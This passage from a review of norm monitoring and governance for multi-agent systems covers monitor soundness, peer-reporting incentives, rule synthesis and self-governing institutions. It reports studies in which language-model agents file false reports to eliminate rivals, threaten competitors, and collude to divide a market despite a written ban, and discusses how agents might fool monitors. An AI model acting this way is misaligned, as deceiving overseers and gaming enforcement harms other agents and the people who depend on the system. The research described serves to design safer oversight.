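Neither blocking nor punishment is enough when an action could do irreversible harm and no check can catch it in time, such as cutting a cable out of sight of any sensor. The designer then has to remove the opportunity, for example by lending cutting tools only for use at a supervised bench.

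## Who detects violations, and can agents abuse the detection?

Before the warehouse can fine anyone over a missing wrench, someone or something has to notice that it is gone, link the loss to a particular robot, and decide whether the tool rule covers the case. Researchers call whatever does this a monitor. It can be a sensor, a program, a person or another agent.

Each step can fail separately. A camera may show an empty shelf but not who emptied it. The loan record names the borrower, but another robot may have taken the wrench after the borrower brought it back. And if the borrower left the wrench on the floor beneath its shelf, even a complete recording does not show whether the borrower broke the rule, unless the institution defines what counts as a return.

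### When the evidence fits both guilt and innocence

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed monitors that see only part of what happens. They call a complete course of events a run, and treat a norm as the set of runs that comply with it. When run r takes place, m(r) is the set of runs consistent with the monitor's observations. The monitor reports a violation if every run in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance if every run in m(r) obeys it. If m(r) contains runs of both kinds, the monitor cannot determine whether the norm was violated.

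Suppose that a borrower must return a wrench by 11:00, and the storekeeper looks at the shelf only once, at noon.

| What happened | Did the borrower comply? | Shelf at noon |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower returned the wrench at 10:40. | Yes | Wrench there |
| The borrower returned the wrench at 11:30. | No | Wrench there |
| The borrower kept the wrench. | No | Empty |
| The borrower returned the wrench at 10:40, and another robot took it at 10:50. | Yes | Empty |

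The storekeeper cannot tell whether the borrower complied, whatever the storekeeper sees. If the storekeeper looked at 11:00 instead, finding the wrench on the shelf would show that the borrower had complied, but finding the shelf empty would still leave the question open. A sensor that logs every time the wrench arrives or leaves would distinguish all four cases.

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports really happened, and complete if it reports every violation that happens. The storekeeper's noon check is sound, but only because it never leads to an accusation. The storekeeper could catch more offenders by treating every empty shelf as proof of guilt, but would then punish the innocent borrower in the last row. Such mistakes raise the fine needed to deter violations. A faulty sensor can also lead to false accusations, because its readings may rule out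 what really happened.

Two monitors together can sometimes detect violations that neither can detect alone. Suppose every wrench must be either on its shelf or in the loan record, but not both. Neither a shelf sensor nor the loan record is enough to check this rule by itself. With both, the designer can detect a wrench that someone took without asking or a loan that the storekeeper forgot to close. Bulling and colleagues show that a computer can check whether a given set of monitors is enough to monitor a given norm, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so large systems may be impractical to check.

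If more sensors are too expensive, the designer can try to infer what she cannot see. If cameras at both ends of an aisle show a robot entering with a wrench and leaving without one, it must have put the wrench down in the aisle. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* presents two methods for reconstructing unobserved actions, and in experiments both detected more violations than traditional monitoring.

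Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, change the norm to fit the monitor. In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, but the camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can enforce a limit of 70 but not 60. Their algorithm finds the enforceable norm that misses the fewest violations of the original. They argue that agents need to know which norm is in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But drivers who are told the weaker norm also learn that they can do 70 without being caught.

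A substitute can also miss the purpose of the original norm. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to give students proper feedback. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but a lecturer could pass this check with a page of empty phrases.

### Central monitors, inspectors and peers

The operator can watch everything herself, send inspectors to check some of it, or rely on the agents to report one another.

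| Who monitors | Coverage | Cost | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central monitor** | Everything that passes through the operator's equipment, but nothing that bypasses it | The operator pays, and pays more as activity grows | Everyone has to trust the operator |
| **Dedicated inspectors** | A sample of places and times | The operator chooses how many checks to pay for | Inspectors may take bribes or miss things |
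| **Peers** | Wherever agents meet, including places without sensors | The agents do the work, so they need a reason to do it | Agents may lie about rivals or protect friends |

An electronic institution's governors provide central monitoring, since they see every message. Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishing robots are closer to inspectors, because a law-breaker meets them only some of the time. Inspections have to be unpredictable, because a robot that knows the inspector always comes on Mondays can safely keep wrenches for the rest of the week. If the inspector checks one loan in four at random, a robot that keeps a wrench has a 25 per cent chance of getting caught.

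Criado, in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, points out that research often assumes monitoring requires no resources, and presents a monitor that selects which of its limited resources to use. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, consider a designer with a fixed budget who must choose among monitors that each observe only part of the system.

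### Paying agents to check one another

Agents can monitor each other across a large system at little cost to the operator, but checking takes effort. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to reward this effort without relying on fines, which agents may escape by changing their identity.

In one example, agents post content on a website that bans abusive comments and copyrighted pictures. An agent pays one token to post. Another agent may volunteer to check the post before it appears, and earns tokens only if it finds a violation. If one post in five breaks the rules by accident, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average. Agents need tokens to post, so those running low have a reason to volunteer.

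An agent that posts pays its token to a randomly chosen agent, and when a checker finds a violation, another randomly chosen agent pays the reward. This keeps the number of tokens constant, which matters because agents with plenty of tokens would stop volunteering, and agents without any could not post.

The scheme can work perfectly when violations are accidental, with a volunteer checking every post, but not when agents break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. The checkers would then have nothing to find and would approve posts without reading them, so agents would gain from submitting bad posts again.

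Alechina and colleagues therefore accept a small number of violations. Suppose a bad post is worth four times as much to its author as a good one. If volunteers check three posts in four, a bad post gets through a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth the same as a good one. In general, if a bad post is worth κ times as much, the system needs to check a fraction 1 − 1/κ of posts.

The designer also chooses a violation rate she can tolerate, such as 1 per cent, and sets the reward at 100 tokens so that a check still earns one token on average. Authors gain equally from good and bad posts at this point, so the payoffs alone do not keep the rate at 1 per cent. The system therefore announces that it will check more posts if violations increase and fewer if they decrease. If the violation rate doubled to 2 per cent, the system would check 87.5 per cent of posts instead of 75 per cent.

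New agents start without tokens and must earn or receive some before they can post. Otherwise, an agent could spend its starting tokens, leave and rejoin under a new name without ever checking anything. Random selection also discourages collusion, because an agent that deliberately posts something bad cannot arrange for an accomplice to find it and collect the reward.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens kept circulating much as the theory predicted. But the simulated agents followed a fixed rule about when to volunteer, so the simulations did not test whether agents that choose for themselves would cooperate. The scheme also assumes that a checker can prove a violation with almost no burden on anyone else, which makes false reports pointless. Violations of many norms cannot be proved this way. For example, whether an advertisement is deceptive is often a matter of judgement.

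### False reports against rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language-model agents do when they can report one another and proof is hard to obtain. They built three simulated settings:

- **Social media marketing.** Agents write posts to advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best. The norms, based on Meta's advertising policies, ban deceptive claims, among other things.
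- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms, based on OpenAI's policies, ban harmful content and misinformation, for example.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The fish reproduce, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left. The norms, based on a United Nations code of conduct, call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

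Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds and used equal numbers of "good" and "bad" agents. Ye and Steinhardt ran every setup with eight random seeds. They created some bad agents by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and others by giving them aggressive instructions. The mildest instructions told agents to win at all costs, and the strongest told them to use reports to get rid of competitors. All agents learned the norms and were asked to report violations.

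At first, any report immediately removed the agent it named, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened rivals in private messages or asked other agents to report them.

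In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, because they all compete for the same votes. Removing any fisher also leaves more fish for the others, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of one that overfishes, because overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

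Some agents filed false reports even when they shared a resource. In the fishing setting, bad agents told only to win at all costs filed far more false reports than those trained on bad data, and most of the agents were removed within three rounds. In the other two settings, agents given this instruction filed only somewhat more false reports than good agents. They needed hints about misusing reports to approach the level of those trained on bad data.

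### Giving less weight to unreliable reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make false reports less effective. The simplest, Checked, has a small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions and remove it only if there is a clear violation. But each report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another. Backfire discourages this by removing the reporter if the check finds no clear violation, whether the report was a lie or an honest mistake.

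RepVote gives each agent a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the small model investigates only when that total reaches 2/3. A report from a new agent is therefore enough on its own to start an investigation, but one from an agent with a poor record is not. The weakness is that an agent can offset its false reports with accurate ones.

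EscRepVote, the last version, makes each false report more damaging than the one before. It replaces f in the formula with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how heavily false reports count. The table applies both formulas to agents with different records, using k = 3.

| Valid reports | False reports | RepVote score | EscRepVote score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
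| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

An agent that lies half the time keeps a score above 0.5 indefinitely under RepVote, but soon loses nearly all its influence under EscRepVote. The drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that an honest agent that is wrong once in ten reports still has its starting score after 20 reports but falls to 0.22 after 200, because old mistakes never expire. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show how much this would matter in a system that runs for months.

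Ye and Steinhardt compared the methods by measuring how many violators and how many compliant agents each one removed. They summarised this in a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of setting and bad agent that they tested.

| Method | Marketing, trained on bad data | Chatbots, trained on bad data | Fishing, trained on bad data | Chatbots, told to misuse reports |
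|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations, though no method was best in all of them. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as the original method when both removed the same share of violators. EscRepVote also needed less checking than the Checked method in eight combinations, because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents.

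Backfire did best when agents lied constantly, because each failed report removed a liar. It did worse than random removal in the chatbot setting with agents trained on bad data. EscRepVote never removes an agent for lying, so a persistent liar that breaks no other norm can stay, although its reports soon carry little weight. A designer might therefore prefer Backfire for a system she knows is full of liars, but would be safer with EscRepVote if she doesn't know what to expect.

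### How much the experiments can show

The users in these experiments were language models, and so was the judge that decided which agents had broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt compared the judge with a stronger model, and the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Most disagreements were about violations that the judge had missed. In the fishing sample, the judge cleared 218 agents, but the stronger model classified 81 of them as violators. Some of the reports that counted as false may therefore have been accurate, particularly in that setting.

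The judge also read the agents' private reasoning, but the small model that investigated reports saw only their actions. If an agent's reasoning showed that it was inventing a product claim but the advertisement looked plausible, the small model might have been unable to detect the violation. Bulling and colleagues describe this problem, which a better reliability score cannot solve.

The instructions may have affected the chatbot results. Agents in early trials seldom reported anything, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded them to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Mentioning the two together may have suggested to agents that they could use reports to climb the leaderboard. But good agents received the same reminder, so the reminder does not explain why bad agents lied more.

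Real attackers might also try to deceive the model that checks reports, which the experiments did not test. In the warehouse, a shelf sensor would be harder to deceive than a language model. If a rival reports that the newcomer's robot has kept a wrench, the designer can check the sensor's log before suspending anyone. Reports from other robots would still be useful where she has no sensors, because the storekeeper can check them, for example by looking behind a crate for a hidden wrench.

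No new agents joined during the simulations, but in an open system a discredited robot could also restore its score to 2/3 by taking a new identity. If the designer gave newcomers a lower score to discourage this, an honest newcomer's first report might go uninvestigated.

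## Who makes the rules, and how do they change?

Giving newcomers a lower reliability score would change a rule that already applies to agents. Operators of open systems often face such decisions. A one-hour limit on loans may suit a warehouse with ten wrenches and 20 borrowers, but 60 borrowers would spend much of the day queueing. New owners may bring robots whose jobs take three hours, or the warehouse may start to lend batteries that need charging before they can be lent again.

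Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) accept in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* that norms fixed at design time can work in a society that is static and fully understood. When circumstances change, however, someone has to redesign all the agents, and some organisations cannot stop work while that happens. Keeping the rules outside the agents avoids the redesign but does not determine what the new rule should be. It can come from the agents' own habits, from software that analyses their conflicts, from a governor that learns by trial and error, or from a vote.

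### Conventions that nobody sets

Two years after publishing their design-time traffic laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz asked in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997) how agents could agree on a rule that no designer had foreseen. In their example, robots have worked in a factory for five years when new parts arrive. The robots can attach the parts with either of two widgets, but two robots that choose different widgets face a costly conversion when they join their parts. Because both widgets were invented after the robots were built, the designer could not have told the robots which one to use. She could only have given them a general way to learn from experience.

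Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a method called highest cumulative reward. Robots meet in random pairs, and each earns 1 if both use the same widget and loses 1 otherwise. A robot adds up what each widget has earned it over a set number of recent meetings, and switches if the other widget has the higher total. For instance, a robot that has only used widget A, with two matches and three mismatches, has a total of −1 for A and 0 for B, so it switches to B. In this game, the method amounts to choosing the widget the robot has seen others use more often.

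They proved that if every agent follows this method, the chance that all of them share a convention approaches certainty as the number of meetings grows. Once they share it, they never abandon it. No method that relies only on an agent's own experience can guarantee this in fewer than roughly n log n meetings for n agents, so doubling the number of robots more than doubles the meetings they need. Part of the delay occurs because the last few robots with the wrong widget may wait a long time to be randomly selected for a meeting.

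In simulations by Shoham and Tennenholtz, agents agreed on a convention more often when they discarded old memories. Each trial had 100 agents and 800 meetings, or 16 meetings per agent on average. When agents remembered everything, more than 85 per cent of them agreed on a convention in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. This rose to 3,298 trials when agents cleared their memories each time they switched choices, because old memories describe choices that other agents have since abandoned.

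The proof also covers the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the warehouse's tool rule. In theory, robots that all used this method would eventually settle on returning their tools. But in simulations of the dilemma, the method was so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered it useless for most practical purposes. The newcomer also has no reason to install it. Emergence therefore suits choices such as the widget better than it suits the tool rule.

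### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment with language models. In the main version, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings but was not told it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

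The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. With only Q and M available, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time at their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. The share rose because agents responded unevenly to experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, agents chose Q in only 45.1 per cent of cases. Small differences of this kind accumulated until most groups settled on M. Tests run only before the agents' first meeting would have missed this bias.

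Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn an established convention. They started with a group whose members all remembered only one letter, then added agents that always used the other one. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point at about 25 per cent of the group. Among the language models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents.

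Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were emergent. They argue that the simulation's code favours the last letter on which two agents matched, making further matches more likely. They also suspect that the models were reproducing accounts of such experiments from their training data. When they showed 14 models the instructions and asked what the setup resembled, most identified a coordination game and its best move, which is to repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

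In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues give a good answer to the claim that the models recited a known result. They point out that the models treated the game as one against a single opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A model replaying a known result also would not let a minority overturn the convention. This does not show that the models would coordinate as easily in a situation unlike anything in their training data. All four models dated from 2023 or 2024, so the exact tipping points are weak evidence about current ones.

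For the operator of a shared system, the more worrying result is how easily one model's convention changed. If a single agent can get 47 others to switch letters, an attacker might get them to switch from a safe habit to an unsafe one without breaking any rule.

### When a habit does harm

Agents can agree on a bad convention. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017) give the example of duelling, which army officers once regarded as an obligation. Many duelled illegally because their fellow officers expected them to. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention extortion in places controlled by the Mafia, where paying is normal but hardly benefits those who pay.

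Haynes and colleagues propose that designers should detect emerging behaviour, evaluate it, and then encourage or discourage it. Suppose warehouse robots start leaving wrenches beside the busiest workbench instead of on their shelves. This saves time for the robots that work there but slows down the others. The designer could compare the average time all robots spend fetching tools before and after the habit began. If the average has fallen, she could make the workbench an official storage area. If it has risen, she could enforce the original rule before more robots adopt the habit.

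Detecting a habit is the difficult part, because it appears only as a pattern in behaviour. Evaluating it also means choosing whose interests count. An average may improve even though one owner's robots, which work at the far end of the building, now spend twice as long looking for wrenches.

### Software that proposes rules

Instead of waiting for agents to find a rule, a program can look for one when it sees them get into trouble. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *IRON*, developed such a program and tested it on simulated traffic. It works roughly as follows at a junction:

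1. **Detect a conflict.** Two cars collide. The program looks back at what each driver could see just before the crash and what each did. One car had another approaching from its left and drove on.
2. **Propose a norm.** The program forbids the action that led to the crash in that situation: a car may not drive on if another is approaching from its left. It announces the norm to all cars.
3. **Test the norm.** The program watches what happens when cars next meet in this way. If cars obey and still collide, the norm is ineffective. If cars disobey and nothing happens, the norm is unnecessary. The program withdraws norms that do badly on either test.
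4. **Generalise.** If separate norms tell cars to stop for a car, a van and a lorry from the left, the program can replace them with one norm about vehicles.

The necessity test protects agents from over-regulation by a program that adds a ban after every accident. Without it, a single freak collision could lead to a permanent ban. But the test depends on some cars breaking the norm, which is harmless in a simulation but could kill someone on a road. A designer would therefore want to try out norms about human safety in a simulation before applying them.

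According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews this research, IRON produced considerably more stable and compact sets of norms than an earlier method called BASE. Compactness matters because agents have to check every norm that might apply to them. In *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues extended IRON to find smaller sets while the system runs.

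Drivers may still have reason to break a norm that prevents collisions, just as the newcomer's robot broke the tool rule. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) addresses this with a program that treats each kind of conflict as a game. The program proposes several norms for the same situation, calculates how well cars do under each, and lets the more successful norms spread through the population. It stops when the share of cars using each norm has not changed for 30 rounds. In simulations, once all cars followed the surviving norms, none could do better by switching to an alternative set. The norms also adapted to the priority cars gave to avoiding collisions. This removes much of the need for enforcement, but only if the program estimates the agents' preferences correctly.

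Translating a goal into a norm can be difficult even with complete records. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) points out that "do not collide" is not a usable norm, because a car does not directly control whether it collides. The program has to find a rule about what agents do that was followed in every recorded sequence of events that ended well and broken in every one that ended badly. Finding such a rule is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing rule that makes it meet these conditions.

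Suppose the warehouse's records show that jobs run late whenever a robot keeps a wrench for more than 40 minutes. The smallest revision would keep the tool rule and shorten the deadline from 60 minutes to 40. Owners would have little to relearn, which is a good reason to prefer small changes. But the records describe how robots behaved under the old deadline. With only 40 minutes, some might borrow the wrench twice for the same job, and the extra trips could cause delays that don't appear in the records.

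### A governor that learns

IRON's norms are sentences that an owner can read. Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, instead trained a governor that decides at every step which actions each agent may take. It learns these restrictions itself, unlike AMELI's governors, which apply a designer's rules. Oesterle and colleagues have in mind systems such as a stock market, where trading programs keep their strategies secret and may learn to exploit any fixed rule.

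At each step the governor observes the state of the whole system and gives every agent a list of one or more permitted actions. The agents choose from their lists, and the governor receives a reward if the result serves the system's objective. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to gradually find restrictions that lead to more reward. It treats agents equally in that any two that see the same thing at the same moment get the same list.

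In the experiment, agents sat in a circle and each played a card at every step. An agent could see only its two neighbours, and earned a reward when its card matched both of theirs. The governor earned a reward only when all the cards matched. Oesterle and colleagues compared this arrangement with agents left to themselves and with a version they called full control. They ran each ten times, for five million steps, at four levels of difficulty.

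| Size of the game | No governor | "Full control" | Learned governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 cards | Good, but not perfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 agents, 5 cards | Some success | Good | Good |
| 15 agents, 7 cards | No success | About half as good as the learned governor | Best of the three |
| 20 agents, 10 cards | No success | No success | All cards matched in at least 15 to 20 per cent of steps, in four runs out of ten |

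In the largest game, the governor forbade about half the cards and let agents choose among the rest, although nobody had instructed it to leave them any freedom. Oesterle and colleagues explain that the governor had a target result but lacked the knowledge to reach it, while the agents could match their neighbours but could not observe the whole circle.

Despite its name, the full-control version could also leave agents a choice, and it did so in the game with 15 agents. The difference was that its agents earned a reward only when the whole circle matched, so they received no feedback about their neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that a governor benefits from agents with good local information, but not that partial restriction beats a central controller with the same information.

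The agents and the governor also had nearly the same goal, and Oesterle and colleagues leave open what would happen if their goals conflicted. The researchers tried to make the governor less restrictive by penalising it for each ban. It then dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training, and in many runs it never found restrictions that worked, even in small games.

The decisions of a governor of this kind are also hard to challenge. If it stops the newcomer's robot from borrowing a wrench at 10:15 and allows it at 10:16, the reason is in the numerical settings of a trained program. The owner cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, predict the next one or plan a job around it. The designer could publish a log of decisions, but the log would not give owners a rule they could challenge. She could limit the damage by setting written bounds on the governor's choices, such as requiring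 any loan limit to be between 30 and 90 minutes.

### Members who amend the rules

The people who use a shared resource can also make its rules. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without exhausting them, and identified eight principles these communities had in common. In *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions*, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis (2012) wrote six of these principles as logical rules that software can execute. The table applies these six to the warehouse.

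| Ostrom's principle | Warehouse version |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register lists which robots may borrow. |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Loans are shorter when tools are scarce. |
| Those affected help to change the rules | Borrowers vote on the loan limit. |
| Monitoring | Someone answerable to the borrowers checks the shelves. |
| Graduated sanctions | A first late return brings a warning and a third brings suspension. |
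| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A borrower can appeal to an arbitrator. |

Ostrom's other two principles are that outside authorities should respect the members' right to organise, and that large systems should consist of smaller institutions nested inside bigger ones.

Pitt and colleagues used the event calculus, a logic for describing which facts become true and which stop being true when an event happens. Suppose the loan limit is 60 minutes, and borrowers vote nine to four to reduce it to 40. When the chair declares the result, "the limit is 60 minutes" stops being true and "the limit is 40 minutes" becomes true, and the software applies the new limit from then on. The declaration has this effect only if whoever holds the role of chair makes it, so the rules must also specify who fills that role and what happens if the chair announces the wrong result.

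In simulations, Pitt and colleagues found that the principles helped institutions last longer and keep more of their members, and that the resources spent on running an institution had to suit its membership. Frequent checks use up resources that members could otherwise share, which is wasteful if nearly everyone complies. The researchers set the simulated agents' behaviour profiles, so the results do not show how members would behave if they were free to look for weaknesses in the voting rules.

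One such weakness arises when every robot has a vote. If 15 robots belong to other owners, the newcomer can register 16 robots and abolish the tool rule by himself. Giving each owner one vote prevents this, as long as the newcomer cannot pose as 16 owners. Giving votes in proportion to deposits makes false identities pointless but lets the richest owner decide.

Language models create a further problem if the agents themselves vote. A hundred agents running the same model may develop a bias as a group that none of them shows alone, as the groups choosing between Q and M did, in which case their votes would be closer to one opinion than to a hundred independent ones.

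A majority can also exploit a minority without cheating. Owners with many robots might vote to let anyone with more than ten robots keep tools overnight. Requiring two-thirds of the votes makes this harder but also protects existing bad rules. With 30 owners, a change would need 20 votes, so any 11 owners who benefit from the current rule could block the change.

### Rules for rule-makers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued, as Haynes and colleagues summarise him, that in a society with only informal norms, people are unsure what the norms require, nobody can change them deliberately, and punishment is haphazard. His remedy was to add rules about rules. A rule of recognition establishes which norms count as law, a rule of change sets out how to alter them, and a rule of adjudication determines who judges violations and how.

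A system for agents also needs ways to recognise its rules, change them and settle disputes about them. The warehouse could make only the rules in a published register binding, let two-thirds of owners amend them with a week's notice, and have an arbitrator hear disputes. Other sources of rules lack some of these provisions. A convention among robots has no rule for how to change it, and a learned governor that revises its restrictions at every step gives owners no text to recognise as the rule.

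King separates two kinds of limit on those who make rules. If a government skips a step in its legislative procedure, it has not made a new law. It should also respect human rights, but it can follow the procedure and still enact a law that violates them. In the warehouse, a vote held without a week's notice would not change the rules. A properly conducted vote to film the staff all day would change them, but the new rule might break privacy law.

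King's software checks for the latter kind of fault across several levels. In one case study, he formalises data-retention regulations, the European directive above them and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Because the higher levels are more abstract, the software first has to work out what a concrete rule means in their terms. When it finds a conflict, it proposes the smallest changes needed to remove it, so that the rules stay close to what their makers intended.

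A rule change can also alter the conditions on which other changes depend. Suppose the owners vote on the same evening to admit five new members and to raise the late fee, and the increase passes only if the new members can vote. Whether the increase is valid depends on when their admission took effect. King's framework includes formal reasoning for such cases.

The question of who should have a say in the rules remains open. The warehouse's operator owns the building and may have to answer for accidents. The borrowers know the work and bear most of the burden of a bad rule. A robot could injure people who walk through the aisles, but they have no robot and so no vote. Buyers had no say over the pricebots either. It seems reasonable to divide the decisions by who is affected. Borrowers can set the loan limit, since they gain and lose by it themselves, but a rule that protects people outside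 the membership should come from an authority that answers to those people, and borrowers should not be able to vote it away.

The open internet may have no such authority. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the ecosystem around OpenClaw, software people use to run their own agents. Its social network, Moltbook, had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of them active. Ruan used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory to list 64 functions that a society's institutions should perform, and found public evidence for at most 19 per cent of them. The ecosystem had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The percentage depends heavily on Parsons's theory and Ruan's yes-or-no judgements, but the ecosystem's problems included an attack on its supply of agent skills that involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. Ruan argues that institutions are easiest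 to introduce now, before the agents' social patterns become fixed.

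## Does external regulation work when it is tested?

Much of the older evidence for external control comes from proofs, prototypes and simulations. Moses and Tennenholtz's proofs concern agents that always obey, the KAoS trial was only a demonstration, and Pitt and colleagues tested Ostrom's principles on simulated agents whose behaviour they had set themselves. This work shows what follows if agents behave as assumed, but not whether the newcomer's robot would behave that way.

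Language models allow a harder test of regulation, because a researcher can give a commercial model the same task with and without a rule and does not know beforehand what the model will do.

### A market with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their escalating fines in this way, comparing them with a written prohibition and with no rules. In their simulated market, two firms run by language models sell two products, A and B. Each firm decides every round how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. One firm makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

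The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and are instructed to maximise long-run profit. They can still collude by dividing the market, so that one makes almost only A and the other almost only B.

The study measures this division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares of a product's sales, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its production between A and B. The researchers compare both with a competitive benchmark, in which each firm makes its most profitable response to the other. At the benchmark, the lower-cost firm has about 64 per cent of a product's sales, so concentration is 0.54. A monopoly's concentration is therefore 86 per cent above the benchmark.

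Each run receives a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A run scores 4 if, for example, concentration is more than 80 per cent above the benchmark, or one firm's specialisation is more than 150 per cent above it.

The written prohibition in each firm's prompt forbids firms to coordinate output, divide the market or hold back production, and warns that someone may be monitoring them. Nobody enforces it. The enforced rules are set out as a governance graph.

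### How a governance graph works

A governance graph is a set of states connected by permitted moves. It resembles a scene in an electronic institution, except that its states describe a firm's legal standing instead of the stage of a conversation. The five states are Active, Warning, Fined, Suspended and Credited.

1. **Publication.** Before the first round, the system issues a fixed file that lists the states, the moves between them and the penalties. The programs that enforce the rules can do only what this file declares.
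2. **Detection.** A program called the Oracle examines the market's public figures in each round. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms that make nearly the same amount of a product for several rounds, high concentration and high specialisation. It applies fixed thresholds and does not consult a language model.
3. **Warning.** When the figures cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the proposed move and that any waiting period is over. It then moves the firm from Active to Warning and adds the evidence to a permanent log.
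4. **Penalties.** If the pattern continues, the Controller moves the firm to Fined and, as a last resort, to Suspended, which forces its production to zero.
5. **Return.** Time limits, clean rounds and credits lead back to Active, but a fined firm gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated.

At the start of each round, both firms receive a notice with their current status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. For example, in round 25 of one run, a firm using GPT-5 Mini received notice that it had paid $3,028.20 in penalties and needed two clean rounds for relief. The programs let the firms choose their own quantities, except during suspensions.

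### Less collusion, but by which measure?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
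| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Concentration above benchmark** | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| **Specialisation above benchmark (higher of the two firms)** | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The governance graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. If the graph had no effect, the chance that all six scores would move in the same direction is 2 in 64, or about 3 per cent. The written prohibition had mixed results. It reduced the score of firms using Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score of firms using GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

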